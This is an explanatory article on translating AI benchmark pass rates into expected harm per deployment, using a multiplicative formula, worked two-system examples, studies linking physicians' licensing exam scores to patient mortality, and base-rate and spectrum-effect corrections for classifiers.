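# Translating exam pass rates into expected harm per deployment

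## What a pass rate leaves out of a harm estimate

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The most common score is the pass rate, or benchmark accuracy, which is the share of test items a system answers correctly. A system that gets 95 of 100 medical exam questions right has a pass rate of 95%. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey of the evidence on AI risks.

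The people who make those decisions also want to know how much damage a system will do. One measure of this is expected harm per deployment, which is the average harm predicted from putting a system to work among real users in a stated setting, for a stated number of uses or length of time. "Expected" has its statistical sense. If each of 10,000 uses carries a one in 1,000 chance of an injury, the expected number of injuries is ten, though the actual number might be six or fourteen.

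The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". A pass rate measures neither, because it gives only the frequency of wrong answers on a test, and many wrong answers harm nobody.

### The formula

To get from test errors to harm, one can multiply through the steps in between:

Expected harm = N × Σ over case types of (share of cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per uncaught error)

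N is the number of cases the system handles. The Σ means you do the multiplication in brackets for each type of case and then add up the results.

The *share of cases* is the fraction of traffic that belongs to a given type. The share for a single condition or kind of request is its base rate (doctors say prevalence), and all the shares together make up the case mix. An exam also has a case mix, which the exam writers chose.

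The *error rate* is how often the system gets that type of case wrong. A test gives an estimate that may be far too low. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), an article on why exam scores do not show that AI can safely triage patients, cites a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Three language models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a tidy written case, but in fewer than 34.5% when real users described the problem in conversation.

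The *catch rate* is the share of errors that a person notices and corrects before they take effect, so (1 − catch rate) is the share that does take effect.

*Harm per uncaught error* is the probability that an error that takes effect injures someone, multiplied by the severity of the injury. Calculating it requires severity weights, which are numbers that represent how bad one outcome is relative to another. If a death has a weight of 1 and a broken wrist 0.02, fifty broken wrists count the same as one death. Someone has to choose these weights, because testing can't determine them.

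A study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, which Sivanathan and colleagues also describe, has figures for several of these steps. The AI system's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but actively harmful recommendations still turned up in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted these recommendations, fully or partly, 59% of the time, so harmful advice got through in about 4.6% of encounters. Follow-up found no adverse patient outcomes. The errors may have been mild, or the study may have been too small to detect rare injuries. Nobody could have worked out the 4.6% or the absence of injuries from the 99% agreement rate.

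Each factor in the multiplication applies only to the cases left by the previous one, so the harm figure has to be an average over the errors that people *miss*. These may be more harmful than the average error, since a plausible mistake is harder to spot than a glaring one, or less harmful, if people check more carefully when the stakes are high.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a medical exam has 100 questions, 90 about routine complaints and 10 about emergencies. Systems A and B both score 95%, but A misses five routine questions and B misses five emergency questions. Each system then handles 100,000 real cases, 1% of them emergencies. Assume, generously, that the error rates from the exam carry over.

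| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 95% | 95% |
| Error rate on routine questions | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Error rate on emergency questions | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Errors in 99,000 routine cases | 5,500 | 0 |
| Errors in 1,000 emergencies | 0 | 500 |
| Accuracy over all real cases | 94.5% | 99.5% |

A makes eleven times as many errors as B, but B gets half of all emergencies wrong. Someone who measured accuracy on the real cases instead of using the exam would conclude that B is much better. A more realistic test therefore does not solve the problem by itself if the tester still counts all errors alike.

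Whether A or B does more harm depends on the other factors. If people catch both kinds of error equally often, B does more harm whenever an uncaught emergency error is, on average, more than eleven times as bad as an uncaught routine one. In an invented example, people catch half of all errors. An uncaught routine error injures one patient in 100, with a severity weight of 1, and an uncaught emergency error injures one in five, with a weight of 10. Harm per uncaught error is then 0.01 for routine cases and 2 for emergencies. A's expected harm is 5,500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 27.5 units, and B's is 500 × 0.5 × 2 = 500 units, about eighteen times as much. For the two to do equal harm, staff would have to catch about 97% of B's emergency errors while still catching only half of A's routine errors.

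The two systems have equal exam scores because of the exam's case mix. If 10% of the real cases were emergencies, as on the exam, each system would make 5,000 errors, and B's expected harm would be ten times higher than before.

The example favors A by assuming that it never misses an emergency, but ten correct answers out of ten are weak evidence of that. A system that gets a quarter of emergencies wrong would still answer all ten correctly about one time in eighteen. If A were such a system, it would miss 250 of the 1,000 real emergencies, and most of its apparent safety advantage over B would be due to luck in the exam.

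Real systems also differ in this way, though the evidence is rougher than the arithmetic. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models (which anyone can download) on 10,000 factual questions and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%, but Ministral's errors fell off faster with severity. On the fitted curves, the number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral with each extra point.

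Of the 210 possible pairs of models, Wang counts 85 with closely matching error rates but clearly different curves when humans rate severity, and only 31 when language models rate it. The human ratings cover 519 answers, roughly 35 from each of 15 models, which seems like weak support for the count of 85. The scale also measures how wrong an answer is, not how much it would hurt anyone.

### What safety benchmarks record

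Most AI safety benchmarks do not record how severe a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. In 166, or 79%, the main or only metric is the proportion of outcomes in one of two categories, such as biased or unbiased, or harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels, based on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. On a five-point scale of that sort, nobody can tell whether a 4 is twice or a hundred times as bad as a 2, and the formula for expected harm needs that ratio.

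Yu and colleagues based these counts on 210 safety benchmarks. They searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with preprints, for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and at least one of a dozen terms such as safety, fairness, privacy or adversarial. They read the abstracts to exclude papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark, then coded the rest in batches until new batches revealed no new patterns. This happened at about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. Two of them had first tested the coding scheme on ten items and compared their labels. For the full set, one author coded each benchmark, another cross-checked it, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

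Stopping when nothing new turns up is a good way to find out what kinds of practice exist, but it is less good for measuring how common each kind is. The 210 benchmarks are neither the whole field nor a random sample of it, and Yu and colleagues describe the counts as "indicative trends". The sample is also broad, with tests of fairness and privacy alongside tests of physical danger. Still, 166 benchmarks mostly count passes and failures while 14 have a reasoned severity scale, and that gap would remain even if many benchmarks were miscounted.

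The review also identifies problems with the error rate, the one factor that benchmarks set out to measure. About 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks that their designers defined in advance, and 68% use isolated, single-turn exchanges, which cannot detect a failure that first appears on the fifth message of a conversation. Nearly all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

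As a remedy, Yu and colleagues turn to probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers break an accident into steps, give each a probability and combine the probabilities with the size of the consequences. They propose estimating harm as failure rate × prevalence × severity, and note that benchmarks supply only the failure rate, so the other two terms have to come from elsewhere. They try out the idea by reweighting refusal scores by how common each kind of request is, and by estimating copyright liability and harm to teenagers in mental-health conversations. Their formula differs from the one above mainly in that its prevalence term includes everything that happens between a failure and its consequences, whereas the longer formula has a separate term for the catch rate. The extra term seems worth including because a hospital or company can change the catch rate without changing the model.

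### The comparator

A severity-weighted error score can mislead if it replaces accuracy, because a system that rarely commits itself will rarely do anything dangerous. *ERRORQUAKE* and the two-system example both seem to support ranking systems by such a score alone, and clinical decision analysis, which weighs missed disease against needless treatment, has its own methods for the weighting. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a paper on voice systems, however, ranks 32 systems by accuracy and by severity-weighted risk, and the two orders agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean identical orders. One of the three safest systems by weighted risk was right just 9% of the time and asked for clarification on 73% of the test's "protective" cases.

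Whether such caution is harmless depends on what happens to the person who needed an answer. An estimate of harm therefore needs a comparator, meaning what would happen without the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The harm from system B's 500 missed emergencies depends on what patients would do without it. If they would otherwise call a nurse who misses 20% of the 1,000 emergencies, the nurse would miss 200, so B adds 300. If they would otherwise get no help and all 1,000 would go unnoticed, B prevents 500 misses. A hospital with a good nurse telephone line should therefore turn B down, but a district with no doctors might reasonably take it, unless it can get A.

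Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools on the kind of questions that generalist doctors send to specialists. Following a system's advice to the letter carried the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Even the highest of these rates was lower than the 37% for a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a test, and an adviser who recommends nothing makes only errors of this kind.

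Specialists rated written advice, so these percentages don't measure how often patients were injured. Doing nothing is also a very weak comparator. The patients behind these questions already had a doctor who was writing to a specialist about them, so the realistic alternative to the AI system is that doctor's own plan or the specialist's reply. Wu and colleagues are right to ask "compared with what?", but a prospective buyer should compare the tool with one of those.

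### Harm per use and harm per deployment

Expected harm per deployment is the total over all N uses, and dividing it by N gives the expected harm per use. A patient deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a rash cares about the harm per use, while a health ministry or an insurer needs the total.

The two figures can rank systems in opposite orders. If an update halves the harm per use and the improvement attracts ten times as many users, total harm rises fivefold. In Yu and colleagues' estimates for teenage mental health, one system has a lower failure rate than another but about seven times the potential harm, because many more teenagers use it.

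For widely used products, N is very large. In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, 2026). If each of them asked one question a week, and one answer in a million led to an injury, there would be more than 300 injuries a week. An exam of ordinary length could not detect an error rate that low.

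Expected harm is the same whether those 300 injuries are spread evenly over the week or all result from one faulty update on a single day. People may well care about the difference, and AI systems could plausibly cause harm in the second way, because many applications rely on a small number of models and a fault in one model can affect every application that uses it.

A popular system can have a larger total harm than a less popular one without being worse. If each use replaces something more dangerous, every additional user lowers the harm in the world even as the harm traceable to the system rises. The comparator therefore has to grow with N, though not necessarily in proportion, because later users may have different alternatives from earlier ones. Some people who ask a free chatbot about chest pain would otherwise have gone to a doctor, and others would have stayed at home. An estimate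 for the whole deployment needs at least a guess at the size of each group.

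## What exam scores predict about doctors' patients

Several factors in the formula for expected harm are hard to measure. One shortcut is to skip them and relate test scores directly to deaths. Researchers can do this for doctors, because doctors sit standardised exams before they practise and hospitals record which patients die.

In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) linked physicians' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the US, to Pennsylvania hospital records from 2017 to 2019. The data cover 150,907 patients, 1,744 physicians and 170 hospitals. All the patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and 4,021 of them (2.66%) died in hospital.

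Each physician's score is an average over the three parts of the exam, measured in standard deviations. A physician one standard deviation above the mean outscores about 84% of colleagues. The analysis adjusts for the patient's age, diagnosis and other illnesses, and for some features of the physician and hospital, such as how many of these patients they treated. After that adjustment, each additional standard deviation was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

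### From an odds ratio to deaths per 1,000

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At 2.66% mortality, the odds of death are 0.0266 / 0.9734 = 0.0273. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.94 gives 0.0257. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability of 0.0250, or 2.50%. The difference is about 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients. The ends of the confidence interval give differences of 0.3 and 2.9 deaths per 1,000.

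If higher scores caused the whole difference, raising every doctor's score in the study by one standard deviation would have prevented about 235 of the 4,021 deaths. That is a lot of people, although the average patient's risk of dying would have fallen only slightly, from 2.66% to 2.50%.

The 2.66% partly reflects how Abulela and colleagues built their sample. When a patient had several hospital stays, they kept the final one if the patient died and a random one if the patient survived. The figure is therefore mortality per patient, which is higher than mortality per stay. An earlier analysis of the same data, by Norcini and colleagues in 2024, covered 196,881 hospitalizations. If about as many patients died in that sample, about 2% of stays ended in death, and the same odds ratio means about 1.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Keeping one stay per patient also leaves out doctors who treated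 a patient on earlier visits and sent them home alive, and it isn't obvious whether that raises or lowers the odds ratio.

Before any adjustment, Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of death to differences between physicians and 12% to differences between hospitals. Exam scores account for roughly 2% of the differences between physicians. On the model's log-odds scale, the slope for scores is about −0.06, so scores contribute a variance of about 0.004 (the slope squared), compared with the 0.20 that remains between physicians. Two doctors with identical scores can therefore have very different results.

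### Who did the research

The paper declares no conflicts of interest, though some of its authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, an owner of the exam. Alex Mechaber, who co-wrote both Pennsylvania papers, spoke as the exam's vice president when USMLE announced the earlier one. Outsiders cannot get the data. Norcini and colleagues found a similar result, with 5.5% lower odds of death per standard deviation. Because both papers use the same records, their agreement shows that the result holds under a different statistical method, but it is not a replication.

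The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a medical education blog's critique of the earlier paper, objects most strongly to attributing a death to one doctor. Hospital patients also depend on emergency staff, specialists, radiologists and whoever is on call that night. Shared care is a good reason to expect a small effect, but it does not explain why there is one. Attributing deaths to the wrong doctor at random would make a real relationship look weaker. It could create a false one only if high scorers tend to have better colleagues or healthier patients.

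Doctors with higher scores may well have better colleagues. US training programs select applicants partly by exam score, so, as the Sheriff of Sodium points out, a small difference in scores can lead to a larger difference in training and jobs. The systematic review *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) raises the same problem. It found correlations between licensing scores and some patient outcomes, but no evidence that introducing a licensing exam makes patients safer.

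### Board exams and supervisors' ratings

Comparing doctors who work in the same hospital is one way to deal with the better-colleagues problem. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) did this for 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for hospital inpatients. The exam was the one the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) uses to certify specialists, and the patients were on Medicare, with a median age of 79. Across 455,120 hospitalizations, 3.5% of patients died within seven days. Seven-day mortality was 8.0% lower for doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than for those in the bottom quarter. At the overall death rate, that is about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations.

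At 30 days the absolute gap was about 3.1 deaths per 1,000 patients, much the same as before. The relative gap was only 3.5%, because 8.8% of patients had died by then. The better doctors' patients apparently kept their early advantage while deaths from other causes increased in both groups.

A 2025 study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospitalizations looked at ABIM's newer test, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, in which practising doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months. ABIM (2025) reports 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 hospitalizations for the top-scoring quarter of doctors than for the bottom-scoring quarter. According to ABIM, this study also compared doctors in the same hospital.

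| Source | Comparison | Relative difference | Fewer deaths per 1,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulela and colleagues | One standard deviation of score | 6% lower odds | 1.6 (0.3 to 2.9) |
| Gray and colleagues | Top against bottom quarter | 8.0% | about 2.8 (1.1 to 4.6) |
| ABIM, 2025 study | Top against bottom quarter | 7.8% | 4.1 (0.5 to 7.7) |

The 8.0% in the 2024 study compares doctors in the top and bottom quarters of exam scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of those two groups are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the 8.0% comes to about 3% per standard deviation, half the Pennsylvania figure. The gap might exist because high scorers go to better hospitals, but it might also be due to chance, since the intervals overlap, or to differences in the exams and patients.

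The last two rows have nearly the same relative difference but quite different absolute differences. If a gap of 4.1 per 1,000 is a 7.8% difference, then about 5% of the bottom quarter's patients died within a week, well above the 3.5% average in the earlier study. The Covid pandemic may be the reason, because the outcomes in the 2025 study come from the two years before each doctor began the assessment in 2022 or 2023. A fixed number of deaths per exam point would therefore not have held from one period to the next, even among American hospitalists.

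The 2025 results look more like a step than the "straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes that ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) described when the 2024 study came out. Doctors in the second and third quarters of exam scores had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer patient deaths per 1,000 than those in the bottom quarter, almost the same as the 4.1 for the top quarter. These figures are reproduced in a hostile commentary, Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*. If the pattern is real, scoring above the bottom quarter matters but scoring higher than that makes little further difference, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

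Sensible Medicine also objects that three of the four authors work for ABIM, that doctors chose whether to enrol, and that a test cannot explain deaths that happened before anyone took it. The last objection rules out the idea that the assessment itself taught these doctors to save lives, but it is weaker against the claim that the score measures something lasting about a doctor. The commentary goes too far in calling the difference "pure noise". The two ABIM studies included only hospitalists, while the first Pennsylvania paper, according to the Sheriff of Sodium, excluded anyone who identified as one, and the results were still in the same direction. But people with a stake in the exam produced all of these studies, and a study by an independent team with access to the data would be more useful than another paper from the same groups.

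Gray and colleagues also looked at milestone ratings, the marks for knowledge, patient care and professionalism that trainees get from supervisors who have watched them work for years. These ratings did not significantly predict patient mortality. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than those of doctors with low ratings, with an interval from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. Because the interval includes modestly lower mortality, the study does not prove that the ratings are worthless. *Association of ACGME Milestones With Other Performance Measures*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies, also found no significant correlation between milestone ratings and patient outcomes (r = −0.08), possibly because supervisors are reluctant to give a colleague a bad mark. These results are a reason not to assume that expert impressions of an AI system predict harm better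 than its test scores do.

Differences are larger where the outcome depends more on the doctor's own decisions. ABIM (2026) reports that 28.6% of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the longitudinal assessment received at least one of 25 low-value services (tests and treatments with little or no benefit), compared with 31% in the bottom quarter. That is 24 fewer patients per 1,000. An ABIM leaflet on an earlier study of outpatients at risk of a missed diagnosis gives 35% lower mortality among patients whose doctors did well on diagnostic questions. It doesn't give death rates, so the reduction could be 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients or three fewer per 100,000.

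### What else a score measures

In Britain, postgraduate exam scores predict which doctors will be sanctioned over their fitness to practise, although the exams barely test it. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, linked scores on five exams to sanctions by the General Medical Council, which can warn doctors, restrict their practice or strike them off. The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for doctors near the bottom of the range (the 2.5th percentile) as for those near the top (the 97.5th). For the general practitioners' knowledge test, the fitted curve implies that about 41 in 1,000 doctors at the low end received a sanction, compared with about 4 in 1,000 at the high end.

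Doctors who scored one standard deviation higher on that test had nearly 50% lower odds of a sanction, but in Pennsylvania only 6% lower odds of a patient's death. A sanction follows mostly from the doctor's own behaviour, while a death from pneumonia depends mainly on the patient's condition.

Sanctions are largely about conduct and trust, and knowing more pharmacology does not obviously make anyone more honest. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that the conscientiousness and care that get a doctor through years of study also keep the doctor from being sanctioned. They argue that poor exam performance leads to sanctions, rather than the reverse, since most of the exams came first. The timing makes it unlikely that the stress of an investigation caused the low marks, but their own explanation is that both outcomes share a common cause. If that explanation is right, a doctor who gained ten extra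 points by cramming would get little of the reduction in sanction risk that usually accompanies higher scores.

The Pennsylvania data show how such associations can mislead. Patients of doctors who had gone to medical school abroad had 17% lower odds of dying, about as large a difference as that associated with three standard deviations of exam score. A natural guess is that this is not an effect of studying abroad, but that the foreign graduates who manage to get licensed in the US are unusually able and determined.

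### Applying the slope to AI

Applying the odds ratio of 0.94 to an AI system that scores three standard deviations above the average doctor on the licensing exam gives a meaningless result, even though the arithmetic is correct. Applying the ratio three times lowers the calculated mortality from 2.66% to 2.22%, or 4.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

The training that teaches doctors to pass exams also teaches them to examine patients, notice when someone is getting worse and know when to ask for help. In the study by Gray and colleagues, doctors who scored in the top quarter called in specialists 2.4% more often than those in the bottom quarter, a habit that a written exam cannot measure. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on exam-style questions, without giving it any of these habits. In the randomised study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, language models did far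 worse in conversation with members of the public than on tidy written cases, a gap that would be very unusual in a doctor.

A model's exam score could still reflect general ability, since models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. The relationship between scores and patient outcomes might even be steeper for AI than for doctors, especially where nobody checks the output. The data on doctors can't confirm or rule out either possibility.

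The studies also cover a narrow range of ability. Every physician in the Pennsylvania study had passed all three parts of the exam. Abulela and colleagues reasonably conclude that their odds ratio probably understates how much the exam's knowledge matters, because the weakest candidates never treated patients. Some AI systems fall below that range and others above it. Nobody has mortality figures for unlicensed doctors who failed the exam, and the step in the 2025 study suggests that extra points may make little difference at the top.

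Wakeford and colleagues suggest why the relationship between exam marks and outcomes might have a different shape in different jobs. Someone selling fruit on a market stall needs arithmetic but gains nothing from calculus, while a researcher in pure mathematics gets almost no use out of school algebra alone. A person who meets problems of every difficulty benefits from each additional bit of skill, because it lets them solve a few more of those problems. In their data, the log odds of a sanction fell in a straight line across the whole range of marks, which fits a job with a wide mix of tasks. On this account, the slope depends partly on the job, so an AI system that only drafts discharge letters could have a flat slope even if it had exactly a doctor's abilities.

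The 0.94 relating scores directly to deaths also includes the rest of the formula (the case mix, the catch rate and the harm per uncaught error) as it was in Pennsylvania's hospitals before the pandemic. It would change if different nurses were catching the mistakes, or if the setting were a telephone app instead of a stroke ward.

The odds ratio is an average over 1,744 physicians, so it may roughly hold for a hospital that recruits 50 high scorers, some of them bad doctors and some excellent. It is a weaker guide for a hospital that installs one AI system, which could be much better or worse than its score predicts. In the Pennsylvania model, patients of a physician one standard deviation worse than others *with the same score* have about 56% higher odds of death, though some of that will reflect sicker patients. If AI systems varied as much, the harm from choosing a bad one could far outweigh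 the 6% difference in odds associated with one standard deviation of exam score, and every patient would get the same system.

### A trial that could measure it

To estimate how harm changes with an AI system's exam score, researchers would have to measure harm across systems with different scores. They could randomly assign a few dozen systems with a wide spread of scores to do the same job in comparable clinics, leave some clinics without AI for comparison, and count injuries and deaths. The number of systems matters as much as the number of patients, because any two systems differ in many ways besides their scores. A trial of only two would show which one was safer but provide almost no evidence about how exam scores relate to harm.

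A trial that counted deaths would need about 163,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.6 deaths per 1,000 between just two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if patients in the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The systems would be obsolete by the time the trial finished. About 5,700 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in low-value services.

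Existing studies have parts of this design. The randomised study with members of the public used three language models, which is too few to fit a slope, and it did not measure whether anyone came to harm. The Kenyan study followed real patients but used only one AI system, so there was no variation in score to relate to their outcomes.

A practical trial would probably count harmful prescriptions or missed diagnoses instead of deaths, because they happen often enough to measure while a system is still in use. Someone would then have to estimate how many of them lead to injuries and how severe those injuries are.

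## Base rates and case mix

Without a trial like that, anyone who wants a harm figure has to estimate each factor in the formula separately. The share of cases is the easiest to start with, because correcting for it often takes only the test results and a count of real cases.

Suppose a detector sorts messages into scams and harmless ones. Its sensitivity, the share of scams it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless messages it leaves alone, is 95%. A moderator mostly wants a different number, the chance that a flagged message really is a scam. Doctors call this the positive predictive value and computer scientists call it precision. It depends on how common scams are:

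| Out of 10,000 messages | Half are scams | 1% are scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 5,000 | 100 |
| Scams flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Both columns describe the same detector. When 1% of messages are scams, there are 99 harmless messages for every scam, so a 5% false positive rate produces far more false flags than true ones. Accuracy still goes up, and a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

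By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged message is a scam equal the odds before the detector has looked at it times the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here that ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and it applies at any base rate. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, a probability of 94.7%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of 15.4%.

The share of flags that are correct is sensitive to small errors in the base rate. It is about 8% if 0.5% of messages are scams and about 27% if 2% are. When scams are rare, the detector's own flags give a poor estimate of the base rate. With 1% scams, this detector flags 5.85% of all messages. If its false positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 5.85% would mean that just over 2% of messages were scams. To estimate the base rate, someone has to read a random sample of messages by hand, including ones the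 detector did not flag.

*SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested a commercial filter that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms on platforms with young users. About half of the test messages were harmful. On the English messages, 96% to 100% of the filter's flags were correct, depending on the type of harm. For social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up things like passwords, 95.7% were correct. With the same error rates but a base rate of 1%, only about 18% of the social engineering flags would be correct.

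For romance scams, the filter raised no false alarms in roughly 120 harmless messages. But a filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages would also raise none in 120 about one time in 40. Tuzhykov therefore also reports a cautious lower bound on the share of flags that are correct, which is 20% for romance scams at a 1% base rate. A vendor could truthfully advertise that every flag in the test was correct even if four in five of a customer's flags could be wrong.

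### Reweighting by case type

Scams and harmless messages are just two case types, and the same method works for any number. The tester measures the error rate on each type separately, then averages those rates using each type's share of the real cases instead of its share of the test:

Error rate in deployment = Σ over case types of (share of real cases × error rate on that type)

Tuzhykov's results show how much this can matter. Across all the languages tested, the filter caught 95.1% of harmful messages written by perpetrators, 89.9% of those in which victims described harm that was still going on, and 63.6% of those in which a third party reported it. Perpetrators wrote 69% of the harmful test messages, victims 22% and third parties 9%, so the filter caught 91.1% overall. Now imagine a school's help channel where third parties write half of the harmful messages and the other two groups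 a quarter each. The filter would catch 0.25 × 95.1% + 0.25 × 89.9% + 0.5 × 63.6% = 78.1%, and would miss 22% of harmful messages instead of 9%. (Tuzhykov sent the reports without the settings that the filter offers for them, so a school that used those settings might do better.)

Weighting each test item by its type's share in real use divided by its share in the test gives the same result. In the school example, each third-party report gets a weight of about 5.5 and each perpetrator's message a weight of about a third. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) use this method for medical classifiers in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. If half the patients in a test are sick but only 1% of those in the clinic are, each sick patient gets a weight of 0.02 and each healthy one 1.98. They also warn against comparing accuracy figures from samples with different prevalences. The 92.5%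 and 95.0% in the first table, for example, belong to the same detector, so the gap between them does not reflect a difference in quality.

If a system reports probabilities, its users also have to correct them for the local base rate. Suppose a classifier trained on data in which half the patients were sick gives a new patient a 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 1% of patients are sick, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Whether 8% is enough to act on depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

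Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when it depends heavily on a type that the test hardly covered. Tuzhykov had only 107 third-party reports, so the reweighted 78.1% has a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.6 for the unweighted 91.1%. If the test had contained no third-party reports, there would have been no results for that type to reweight, and the school would have had no warning of the problem.

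### The spectrum effect

All of this assumes that the error rate within each type stays the same when the system moves from the test to the real world. Flores and colleagues explicitly assume that the proportions of sick and healthy patients may change, but that the patients in each group still resemble those in the same group in the test. They think this holds in many clinical contexts, but clinical researchers have found many ways for it to fail.

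In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. Their examples, carcinoembryonic antigen (a blood marker for bowel cancer) and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, had both raised hopes and then disappointed doctors. Researchers now use the term "spectrum effect" for variation in a test's performance between groups of patients.

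First10EM's *Spectrum bias* gives the example of a chest X-ray, which is very good at finding a large collapsed lung in a sick patient but misses tiny collapses in people who are otherwise well. "Collapsed lung" is one diagnosis, but it covers both easy and hard cases, so the X-ray's sensitivity depends on the proportion of each. Suppose a test finds 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. In a hospital where 80% of the cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is 86%. In a screening programme where 20% are advanced, it is 59%.

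Case mix also matters among people who don't have the disease. Healthy volunteers are easy to clear, but patients with a different illness that causes the same symptoms are not. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching chapter, warns that studies that recruit the sick and the healthy separately often end up with people whose status is more clear-cut than in practice. Sensitivity was always open to this problem. According to Feinstein's *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, Yerushalmy introduced the term in 1947 to mean the capacity to make a correct diagnosis in *confirmed* cases, and doctors can confirm the obvious cases most easily.

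People who build AI tests also often collect the harmful and harmless items separately. This doesn't always make the system look better than it would in use. Tuzhykov deliberately made most of the harmless messages difficult. The filter wrongly flagged 10 of 171 messages that were near-copies of harmful ones with the harmful part removed, and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the other 358, which included 99 ordinary messages on unrelated subjects. Most messages on a real platform are presumably like those 99, so the false positive rate would probably be lower than in the test, and the 18% calculated above may be too pessimistic. But finding no false positives in 99 messages is still compatible with a false positive rate of 3%, which would be no improvement on the test.

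Textbooks have not always taken the spectrum effect into account. *How to read a paper*, a BMJ guide to studies of diagnostic tests, describes sensitivity and specificity as "virtually constant whatever the prevalence". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), a later BMJ article, describes how test performance varies between settings. The two can be reconciled. If flu becomes twice as common in January but the cases look the same as in November, a flu test will find the same share of cases as before. However, whatever makes prevalence differ between places often changes what the patients are like as well.

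In the standard example, general practitioners refer the patients whose symptoms worry them. The specialist therefore sees more disease, and more advanced disease, which makes a test's sensitivity look high. The specialist's healthy patients also have worrying symptoms, so specificity may look low. Someone who applies both figures to general practice and corrects only for prevalence will overestimate how many sick patients the test finds there and may overestimate the number of false alarms. The BMJ guide addresses part of this problem by recommending that researchers include both mild and severe disease, and it reports that only 27% of published studies clearly defined the range of people they tested.

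If conditions have only become more or less common, reweighting the error rates is enough. Reweighting also works if the balance between early and advanced disease has shifted, as long as the tester measured the error rate for each stage. It doesn't work if the same disease at the same stage now reaches the system in a different form.

Reweighting also can't account for how people use a system's answers. In the randomised study with members of the public, the language models scored 94.9% on tidy written cases by themselves, but people using them identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The models named a relevant condition in most of those conversations, so part of the loss came after they had answered.

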